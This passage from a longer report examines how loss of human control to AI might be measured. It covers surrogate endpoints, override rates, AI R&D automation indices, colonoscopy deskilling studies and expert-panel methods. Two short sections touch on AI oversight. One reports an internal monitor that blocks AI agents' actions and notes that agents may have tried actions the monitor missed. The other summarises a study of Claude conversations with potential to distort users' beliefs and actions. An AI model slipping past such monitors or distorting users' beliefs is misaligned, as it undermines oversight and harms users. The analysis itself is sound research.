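### Outcomes borrowed from another group

The least demanding method can use data on the treatment and the final outcome from different people. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) assumes two datasets. Both record several of the same short-term results, but only the first, which comes from an experiment, records the treatment, and only the second records the final outcome. Researchers use the second dataset to learn how the short-term results predict the outcome, then calculate a predicted outcome, called the surrogate index, for the people in the experiment.

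Suppose an experiment with smaller classes raises maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 4. In older school records, the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. The predicted effect on the graduation rate is then 5 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 percentage points, although no pupil in the experiment has reached graduation age.

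This prediction gives an estimate of the treatment's effect if three assumptions hold. The first is that no hidden factor in the experiment influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this. The second, surrogacy, is Prentice's fourth criterion, usually applied to several short-term results at once. The third, comparability, is that people with the same short-term results and background have the same distribution of final outcomes in both datasets.

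Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and the treatment records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they estimated an effect on employment close to the one found with the full nine years of Riverside data, with standard errors 35% smaller. They suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have passed such tests.

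They could run the test because they had the nine-year results that the method treats as missing. They write that surrogacy has "no testable implications" when the treatment and the outcome really are in separate datasets, so no pattern in the data could contradict it.

Other statisticians have found ways the assumptions can fail. For example, *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* points out that the index inherits any bias in its prediction model.

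*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) examines a setting in which researchers fit the model to the first participants whose outcomes are known and apply it to everyone, so an error about the first group carries over to the rest. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that surrogacy can fail even if the treatment works entirely through the short-term results, because something unrecorded may influence both those results and the final outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) relaxes surrogacy and comparability by comparing average results across past experiments. This requires more known outcomes, because researchers need at least as many completed experiments as the model has short-term periods, and usually far more.

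With the surrogate index, researchers studying lost control over society can at least look for outcomes elsewhere, perhaps in the past. Comparability would then mean that a given level of delegation to AI carries the same risk as the same level of delegation did in the earlier cases, which only outcomes from the AI case could confirm.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can harm patients on average even when it improves a surrogate and improving that surrogate is good for patients on average. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example about heart drugs from Chen and colleagues (2007). The table applies the example's probabilities to 1,000 patients of two kinds, whom doctors cannot tell apart.

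| | 300 patients who need a normal rhythm | 700 patients who hardly need one | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm without the drug | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| Normal rhythm with the drug | 237 | 693 | 930 |
| Survivors without the drug | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Survivors with the drug | 232 | 693 | 925 |

Patients of the first kind have a 98% survival rate with a normal rhythm and 0% without one. For patients of the second kind, the rates are 99% and 98%. The drug gives many more people a normal rhythm, but almost all of them hardly needed it, while 57 patients who did need a normal rhythm lose it.

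The drug raises the share of patients with a normal rhythm by 62 percentage points. Survival would be 30 points higher if every patient were given a normal rhythm than if none were. Yet the drug causes 49 more deaths per 1,000 patients, while multiplying the two effects predicts that it would save about 187 lives. Side effects don't explain the deaths, because in this example the drug has none and affects survival only through the heart's rhythm. The multiplication fails because the hidden difference between the patients affects both their rhythm and their survival.

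Something similar could happen with delegation. A law might restore human review in 700 firms that make trivial decisions but lead 300 firms that run payment systems to abandon it. The overall share of firms with human review would rise, but people would have less control over important decisions.

Outcome records would expose the error in the heart example. Of the 692 untreated patients with an abnormal rhythm, 97% survive, compared with 10% of the 70 treated patients who still have one. This difference violates Prentice's fourth criterion, but an investigator who had recorded only rhythms would not detect the violation.

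*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions from VanderWeele that researchers can still ask when they lack outcomes. Might the treatment harm people by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might another factor explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? The third problem is the one in the heart example. Answering "probably not" to all three gives some reassurance, but the answers are judgements.

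*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three formal conditions that rule out the paradox: better surrogate values go with better outcomes, the treatment does not worsen the surrogate, and treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. Only the second can be checked without outcomes. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) uses similar conditions and warns against taking them for granted.

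Yin and colleagues' test needs no assumptions about hidden factors, provided the treatment is randomised and affects the outcome only through the surrogate. The test rules out the paradox only if the surrogate's effect on the outcome exceeds a threshold calculated from the data. In the heart example, the threshold is about 0.37 and the effect is 0.30, so the test correctly does not rule out the paradox. To apply the test, researchers need an estimate of this effect and the outcomes of untreated patients from an earlier study.

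### A policy with no outcome data

Suppose a government subsidises automation, and a randomised trial across many economic sectors shows that the subsidy raises a sector's chance of crossing a delegation threshold from 0.3 to 0.6. The government wants to know how much the subsidy changes the probability of the final outcome, in which people permanently lose control of the sector, but nobody has ever recorded that outcome.

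With no further assumptions, the subsidy's effect on the final outcome can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Every sector might keep control without the subsidy and lose it with the subsidy, or the other way round. The trial can't rule out either possibility because it measured only the threshold.

To get further, the government has to assume something about how crossing the threshold relates to losing control. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the risk of losing control in sectors that cross and *p*<sub>0</sub> the risk in sectors that don't, and assume that each risk is the same with and without the subsidy. This is Prentice's fourth criterion again. The overall risk is then 0.6*p*<sub>1</sub> + 0.4*p*<sub>0</sub> with the subsidy and 0.3*p*<sub>1</sub> + 0.7*p*<sub>0</sub> without it. Subtracting the second from the first gives

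effect = 0.3 × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>).

Since each risk lies between 0 and 1, the effect lies between −0.3 and 0.3. If the government also assumes that crossing never lowers the risk, *p*<sub>1</sub> is at least *p*<sub>0</sub>, and the effect lies between 0 and 0.3.

As the heart example showed, the formula can fail even if the policy acts only through the indicator, which is the justification people often give for it. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) explains that the surrogate and the outcome must also have no unrecorded common cause, and that this condition often fails even in perfect randomised trials. If the subsidy acts only through the indicator but hidden differences between sectors remain possible, the range is −0.9 to 0.9. At the upper extreme, the subsidy pushes 60% of sectors over the threshold and holds back the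 30% that would otherwise have crossed. If crossing destroys control in the first group and would have preserved it in the second, 90% of sectors lose control because of the subsidy.

| Assumptions | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1 |
| The subsidy acts only through the indicator | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| The subsidy acts only through the indicator, and crossing never lowers any sector's risk | −0.3 | 0.6 |
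| Sectors with the same indicator value have the same risk with and without the subsidy | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sectors with the same indicator value have the same risk with and without the subsidy, and crossing never lowers that risk | 0 | 0.3 |

The trial result is the same in every row. Even if auditors studied many more sectors and measured the two probabilities more precisely, the ranges would not change. The negative values in the third row are the surrogate paradox. Crossing is never safer for any sector and the subsidy makes crossing more common, yet the subsidy could reduce the number of sectors that lose control.

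The indicator data affect these ranges only when combined with an assumption. If the subsidy had raised the chance of crossing only from 0.3 to 0.35, the fourth row would run from −0.05 to 0.05, but the first row would still run from −1 to 1.

With outcome records, the effect could be identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions would fix it to one value instead of a range. If 25% of sectors that crossed eventually lost control, compared with 5% of those that did not, the formula would give an effect of 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.06. For the world as a whole, such percentages may never exist, so *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> could only be probabilities that somebody judged reasonable.

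A narrow range can also be wrong. If the law that requires a human signature on every decision reduces the chance of crossing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3, the formula predicts, with the same risks of 25% and 5%, that the overall risk will fall from 17% to 11%. But the indicator would look the same whether or not clerks read what they sign. If they don't, sectors that stay below the threshold may be no safer than those above it. The risk would then be 25% everywhere, an increase of 8 percentage points instead of a fall of 6.

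The assumption that crossing never lowers the risk is also open to dispute. A power company that handed its cyber defence to AI might be less likely to lose control of the grid to an attacker. An analyst who reports a range of 0 to 0.3 has ruled this out by assumption and should tell readers so.

### Reporting rules and levels of evidence

Medical researchers now have guidelines for disclosing such weaknesses. Under the CONSORT-Surrogate checklist by Manyara and colleagues, investigators reporting a completed trial should state that their main outcome is a surrogate, name the final outcome it replaces, and give the evidence that it is valid for this treatment, disease and population, or say that such evidence is lacking. They should also discuss whether the trial could have detected harms and say how they plan to verify the result on the final outcome. A companion guideline for trial plans,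 *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), encourages investigators to collect final outcomes even when the trial is too small to test for an effect on them, because others can use the data for validation later.

Of 109 trials from 2005 and 2006 that relied on a surrogate, only 37 discussed whether it was valid. Manyara and colleagues could not find a good example of a trial report showing that investigators had told participants about the surrogate, so they adapted an example from a published plan.

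Anyone who publishes an indicator of lost control could follow most of this advice today. They could name the final outcome and state that nobody has validated the indicator against it. But they would struggle to write the verification plan unless they chose a lesser outcome that people can record.

Agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for also need to judge how good the evidence for a surrogate is. Weir and Taylor describe a scale with three levels:

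| Level | Evidence that the surrogate is valid |
|---|---|
| 3 | An understanding of the disease makes the link plausible |
| 2 | Studies of patients show that the surrogate and the final outcome go together |
| 1 | Randomised trials show that treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the final outcome |

For level 1, the trials should cover the same disease and class of treatment as the intended use. Lassere proposed a stricter scheme in 2008 that scores study design, outcome and statistical evidence from 0 to 5 each, and deducts points for contrary evidence or signs of harm. The top scores are reserved for at least three randomised trials and for surrogates that predict death.

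An indicator of delegation could reach level 3 for lost control over society. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism that connects delegation to lost control, though Jedlička disputes it. Levels 2 and 1 would require recorded cases of lost control, and there are none.

Researchers could reach a higher level of validation by studying a smaller outcome, such as whether a bank can return to human lending within a month. They could reach level 2 by comparing banks that delegate to different degrees, and a large bank could start on level 1 by randomly assigning its branches to different rules. The higher level would apply only to the outcome they had recorded. For society as a whole, the indicator would still be at level 3, one level below where extra heartbeats stood as an indicator when doctors began prescribing drugs to suppress them.

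## Proxy measures and tests of reversal

Researchers cannot record a society losing control to AI, but they can record which tasks and decisions people hand over and whether people can take them back. Proxy endpoints are observable intermediate results that researchers use in place of the final outcome, such as override rates and labour's share of income. A reversal test is an exercise or accident that shows whether people can take back a task or decision. It produces a real outcome, as the heart trial did, but only for the clinic, firm or court where it happens.

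### Measures of delegation

An override rate is the share of an AI's recommendations that people reject. Boudreaux proposed tracking it, among other trends, in his interview with RAND. Many organisations already keep the records needed to calculate it, but changes in the rate are hard to interpret.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 loan recommendations a month, of which 50 are wrong, and staff overrule 45 of the wrong ones, for an override rate of 4.5%. A year later the rate has fallen to 0.9%. The AI may have improved, so that it makes only ten mistakes and staff catch nine. Or it may still make 50 mistakes, and staff catch only nine because they have stopped reading closely. The override rate is the same in both cases, but one wrong recommendation gets through in the first and 41 in the second.

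Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has published how often a monitor blocks its internal AI agents, and the figure is ambiguous in the same way. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checks each action before it runs, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. The agents may rarely have tried anything they shouldn't, or the monitor may have missed it when they did. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those cases reach a person.

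Labour's share of income is the part of a country's income that goes to workers in wages and benefits, with the rest going to owners as profit, interest or rent. It bears on gradual disempowerment because people's influence depends partly on employers needing their work. But it also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it averaged about 64% in American business outside farming from 1947 to 2000 and was below 58% in 2010, long before companies could buy AI that did office work. Economists have attributed the decline to foreign competition, cheaper machinery and the market power of large companies, among other things. The share could also hold steady while people lost influence, if companies kept paying staff to approve decisions the staff no longer understood.

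In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a similar measure for AI research, the capital share of spending. If a laboratory spends $80 million on computers and $20 million on researchers, the capital share is 80%. They want such data because the available evidence, mostly tests of what AI can do, may not reflect how much work companies automate or whether people can still oversee it. However, more expensive chips would also raise the capital share, even if researchers handed no decisions over to AI.

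Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tries to measure directly how much research and development work people have handed over to AI. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that AI collaborated on or led more than 90%. None of the work was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the earlier figure as 1% in March.

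Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the models overstate AI's part in the work, the index will be too high. People outside the company could check this by rating a sample of the same records without seeing the models' answers, but outsiders rarely get that access. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

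Even an accurate figure of 26% would not show how much control people had given up. A laboratory with 100 projects, all led by people, might add 35 small AI-led projects that nobody would otherwise have had time for. AI would then lead 26% of the projects, but people would still lead the original 100. The figure would be the same if AI had instead taken over 26 of the original projects.

A change in the mix of users can also change a delegation statistic. In an *Economic Index* report, Anthropic found automation patterns in 77% of business uses of Claude through its programming interface, compared with about 50% of uses on the Claude.ai website. If each made up half of all use, the combined rate would be 63.5%. If business grew to four-fifths of use, the rate would rise to 71.6%, even if no business or individual delegated more.

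### When adoption is not a loss

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the more basic objection that many of these proposals do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. A programmer who has AI write all her code may be able to build things she could not build before. Many people would see this as a gain, so a statistic that counted it as lost control would not persuade them to act.

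The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews and other social research on the people who use AI in a given way. Researchers could also ask these people whether they feel disempowered, or test how well they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more influence over the result than one who types prompts and picks the best output. One reply gives the piano as an example of a technology that greatly extends what people can do, because its design suits a human player.

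Another option is a formal measure of power, which averages how well someone could pursue many different goals from their present position. The post cautions that someone given a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons isn't particularly empowered. A measure that assumed people knew the best button to press would still score that person very highly.

The most practical suggestion is to test whether reviewers are rubber-stamping by sending them examples they ought to flag. Airport security managers similarly add images of weapons to X-ray pictures of bags. At the bank whose override rate fell to 0.9%, auditors could plant 20 faulty recommendations among the real ones. Staff who still catch nine mistakes in ten would flag about 18 of them, while staff who catch nine in 50 would flag about four. The test therefore separates the two explanations that the override rate could not.

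Another reply to the post points out that auditors will tend to plant the failures they expect, which are also the easiest to define. It adds that planted errors miss cases where a reviewer correctly identifies an error but the organisation fails to act on it, because managers fear legal liability or respond too slowly. The bank's test would have to measure whether the bank changed the decision after the reviewer flagged it, and how long that took. It would also have to include mistakes that the bank's own staff had not thought of, which is a reason to let outsiders design some of them.

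### Signs of disempowerment in Claude conversations

Researchers can also look for harmful use in conversations between people and AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might submit an AI-drafted public comment that misstates their position. Loss of skill does not count by itself, so sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation are not disempowered.

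A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then separately rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort beliefs, value judgements and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including emotional attachment to the AI and treating it as an authority. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the researchers looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user regretting sending a message the AI had written.

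| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken distorted actions | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. No conversation was rated as showing that a user's value judgements had actually been distorted. Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to mention it.

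The checks on the classifier also don't rule out errors in the other direction. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that rated everything as mild would be off by more than one level only when the human chose severe. Mistakes matter more when the thing measured is rare, and the 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the process wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, 750 of those cases, about two-thirds, would be false.

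Large differences between conversation topics are less likely to come from such errors. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. This supports the forum post's objection, because a statistic on AI adoption would be highest in software development, where this kind of harm was rarest.

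The results also cast doubt on self-report as a remedy. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. People may not feel disempowered at the time, or they may prefer to defer. Such conversations also appear to have become more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed.

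Their measure concerns individuals in particular situations, whereas they describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural. They expect the two to be connected through work, because teams of people and AI may produce results that do not reflect the people's values and still outcompete teams without AI. But their study would count a worker as empowered if she lost her job to AI, understood exactly why and acted on her own values throughout, even though she would have lost much of the influence that concerns Kulveit and colleagues.

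### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors perform colonoscopies to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this rate to measure how well doctors worked without AI after they had become accustomed to it.

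In November and December 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors were learning the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

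| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, the detection rate in examinations done without it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma in these examinations were 31% lower than before. A study that compared only the days with and without AI after its introduction would have shown a gain of about three points from using it. But doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than they had before its introduction, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits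 because it had already affected doctors in the comparison group.

Other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. These patients were more often men, which should have raised the detection rate, and slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers could adjust for these differences but not for unrecorded ones, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether busier doctors had hurried.

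The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as one would expect if that rate was partly luck. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause. Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" in a published reply to letters about it.

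*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods.

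Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian ones had stopped. The Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill, but it was too small to rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to odds 24% lower than before, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

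Whether a lower rate without AI is a problem depends partly on what doctors do instead. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use a reliable tool practise part of a task less and focus on other parts. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule practice with it switched off. Banks and government agencies could do both, and the audits would give researchers a series of outcomes to compare with override rates and other measures of delegation.

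### An outage and a false record

Accidents can also test reversal. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand, hospitals postponed operations and many British GP practices went back to paper. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines one at a time. Most large American airlines were close to normal within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, largely because its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the changes.

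Such an outage is useful to researchers because it affects many organisations at once, whether or not they have prepared. Researchers could compare how heavily each airline relied on automatic scheduling beforehand with how long it took to recover. The test is limited, though, because staff knew that the computers would come back, and a few days without them reveals little about skills that fade over years. Staff also didn't have to decide to stop using the software, because it had already stopped working.

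People wrongly trusted Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, while it remained in use. From 1999 it recorded shortfalls in local branches' accounts, and the Post Office treated these shortfalls as money that the branch managers had lost or stolen. By 2015 the Post Office had prosecuted more than 700 managers. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the managers had no access to the technical records that might have provided it.

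The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published accounts from several managers in 2009. About 550 managers later sued the Post Office together, and in 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024. People did regain control over deciding who was guilty, but for many managers this took two decades, and some had died by then.

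The Post Office's Horizon accounting software, though not AI, illustrates the weakness of override rates. For years, the rate at which courts rejected its figures would have been close to zero, just as it would have been if the figures had been right. Correction depended on managers who remembered their own accounts, on reporters and independent accountants, and on a court that could make the Post Office disclose records of known faults. None of these people relied on Horizon for their view of what had happened.

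### Proxies tested against other proxies

The colonoscopy studies measured growths, although the outcome that matters to patients is cancer. Norway's national registry records polyps of at least 5 millimetres because doctors can count them without waiting for laboratory results. The detection rate for these polyps is a proxy for the adenoma detection rate, which is itself a proxy for the risk of later cancer. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is less well validated than the adenoma detection rate.

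Each link in such a chain adds uncertainty. Suppose a new measure has a correlation of 0.8 with an established one, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. If the errors in the two links are unrelated, the new measure's correlation with the outcome is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they are related, it can lie anywhere within

0.8 × 0.8 ± √(1 − 0.8²) × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.64 ± 0.36,

which is a range from 0.28 to 1. The new measure might track exactly the part of the established one that has least to do with the outcome. The table continues the calculation for longer chains in which every link has a correlation of 0.8.

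| Links | Correlation with the outcome if errors are unrelated | Lowest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.51 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.84 |

With three links, a measure could rise as the outcome became less likely, even if the correlation at each link was strong. A researcher might test the share of unreviewed decisions against the number of planted errors staff catch, and then test that number against how quickly a bank can return to human lending. Both links could have a correlation of 0.8. But there is no data on the third link, from banks that cannot return to human lending to a society that has lost control, so the researcher has no third correlation to put into the calculation.

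Errors are especially likely to be related when the same instrument produces both measurements. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actual harm were more common in conversations where users were more attached to the AI or treated it more as an authority, and they recommend monitoring these conditions. The association is plausible, but Claude rated both the conditions and the harm from the same transcripts. If it counted emotional language as a sign of both attachment and regret, the two ratings would be correlated even if attachment had no effect on harm. Interviews of some users by people who had not seen the ratings would be a better test.

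The link between a proxy and what it stands for can also weaken after researchers have validated it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, gives the example of public comments on proposed regulations. Agencies often take the coherence, style and number of comments as rough signs of how much people care. Once anyone can have AI write a fluent comment, those signs no longer reflect effort or knowledge, even if every comment comes from a real person and breaks no rule. An agency that carefully tested its methods ten years ago would misread the public today. Measures of delegation could become less reliable in the same way, because the spread of AI changes both what they measure and the records they use.

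### From one clinic to a whole economy

Even if tests of every hospital, bank and ministry showed that 95% could work without AI, this might not be good evidence that people were still in control, because each test takes place while everything around the organisation keeps working. If the Polish doctors had lost their skill completely, their centres could have hired doctors trained elsewhere. Other airlines could carry some of Delta's passengers. Branch managers could appeal to judges who did not work for the Post Office.

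Suppose each of a country's 100 hospitals needs ten extra doctors to manage for a month without AI, and the country has 50 to spare. Every hospital would pass the test if tested alone, but if the AI failed everywhere at once, only five could get the doctors they needed. Hospitals also need electricity, payments and deliveries, and the suppliers of these may be unable to work without AI even if the hospital can.

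Testing organisations separately can also make the position look worse than it is. A bank would fail the test if it would lose its customers by returning to human lending alone. If a law required every bank to return to human lending, none would gain an advantage, and they might all manage the change. Results from single organisations could therefore be wrong in either direction, and the size of the error depends on how the organisations affect one another.

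Some harms appear only when many organisations or people act at once, so testing a single action would not reveal them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that developers can address a single toxic output with alignment techniques, which are methods of making a model behave as intended, but a million coherent submissions that break no rules can exceed an agency's capacity to process them.

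Judging whether a reversal has succeeded also requires outsiders. The High Court could do this for Horizon because it had other witnesses and records, and foreigners might do it for a country whose institutions all used the same AI. The world economy has no outsiders to judge a reversal or to lend it doctors, engineers and working computers.

Researchers could reduce the gap by testing connected organisations together. A hospital, its suppliers and its bank could switch off their AI for the same week, and researchers could compare the result with what separate tests had predicted. They could then repeat this for a city or an industry. If the joint results were consistently worse than predicted, the difference would indicate how much the organisations had been relying on one another. Each larger test would also be more expensive and more dangerous, because fewer people outside it could help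 if it failed. At some size researchers would have to stop and assume that the pattern continued for the whole economy, which they could check only by switching off all of its AI.

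## Outcomes judged by experts

Nobody can switch off an economy's AI to see whether people still control it, but experts on that economy can estimate what would happen if someone did. If enough of them judged whether people had lost control in each sector and year, researchers could test indicators against those judgements in place of the outcome they can't observe. The judgements would then serve as a reference standard, meaning the best available judgement of whether the outcome is present. Their quality as a standard would depend on how often the experts were wrong, and even more on whether they were wrong about the same cases.

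### Committees and composites in medicine

Medical trials already use expert judgements as outcomes. When an outcome requires judgement, such as whether an arrhythmia caused a death, trial organisers often leave the decision to an adjudication committee. Typically, staff remove anything that reveals the treatment from the patient's file, then two doctors read it separately and classify the event using written definitions. If they disagree, a third doctor or the full committee decides.

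The committee will make some mistakes, but if these are equally common in both treatment groups, they usually make a drug's effect look smaller than it is without reversing it. Doctors can also check some verdicts later against an autopsy or a scan. A panel on lost control could copy the written definitions and the separate readings, but it would have no comparable way to check its verdicts later.

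Trials often combine the events that a committee confirms into a composite endpoint, which counts a patient as soon as any one of them happens. Heart trials commonly combine heart attack, stroke and death from heart disease. Counting more kinds of event allows a smaller trial, but it gives events of different severity the same weight. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group, the composite combines death with hospital admission for chest pain. On placebo, 20 patients die and 100 others are admitted. On the drug, 25 die and 60 others are admitted. The composite is 29% lower on the drug, at 85 patients instead of 120, although more patients died.

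People might lose control of lending while keeping control of the police, so any verdict on a whole society would also combine judgments about different areas. Political scientists have faced the same difficulty for decades in measuring democracy.

### How V-Dem combines its experts

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, turns the judgements of more than 4,200 experts into yearly scores for countries. For one question, experts rate how free a country was from political killings, on a scale from 0 (systematic killings, typically approved by leaders) to 4 (none). They can't look up the answer, partly because governments hide such killings. About five experts therefore rate each country separately, and a statistical model combines their ratings (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026, *The V–Dem Measurement Model*).

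A plain average would be misleading because experts use the scale differently, and what one calls "somewhat" free another may call "mostly" free. The model treats the true level of freedom as a hidden quantity, *z*, which each expert perceives with some error. Each expert also has their own thresholds for moving from one rating to the next. If *τ* is an expert's threshold for the top rating and *σ* is the typical size of their errors, then

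P(top rating) = 1 − *F*((*τ* − *z*)/*σ*),

where *F* is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, let *z* be 1 and *σ* be 0.5. A lenient expert with a threshold of 0.8 gives the top rating 66% of the time, and a strict one with a threshold of 1.3 gives it 27% of the time, though both perceive the country equally well.

The model estimates the thresholds, the error sizes and *z* together. It gives more weight to experts whose ratings closely follow the estimated differences between cases, and it gives each country's score a range that widens when the experts disagree or seem unreliable. When Pemstein and colleagues simply averaged the ratings for the Netherlands, the margins of error were so wide that the scores for the years of Nazi occupation overlapped with those for peacetime, whereas the model clearly separated the two.

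Comparing countries is harder, because most experts rate only one. So V-Dem also asks them to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, called anchoring vignettes. Since the experts all read the same facts, a consistent gap between two experts' ratings shows that their thresholds differ. Some experts also rate a second real country.

A panel on control over AI could do the same. The two countries in the lending example, one with trained loan officers in reserve and one without, would make good vignettes. An expert who gave them the same rating would be measuring delegation instead of lost control. But vignettes can't show whether experts know the facts of a real case, because whoever writes a vignette supplies all the facts.

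Experts tend to judge a long stable period as a whole, and V-Dem's software lets them drag one rating across decades. Fifty identical yearly ratings would look like fifty separate agreements, so the model Pemstein and colleagues describe counts a stretch in which nobody changes a rating as a single observation. But the model has no general correction for mistakes that experts share. Pemstein and colleagues write that it "largely assumes away the potential for systematic rater biases" beyond differences in thresholds.

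### The dispute over democratic backsliding

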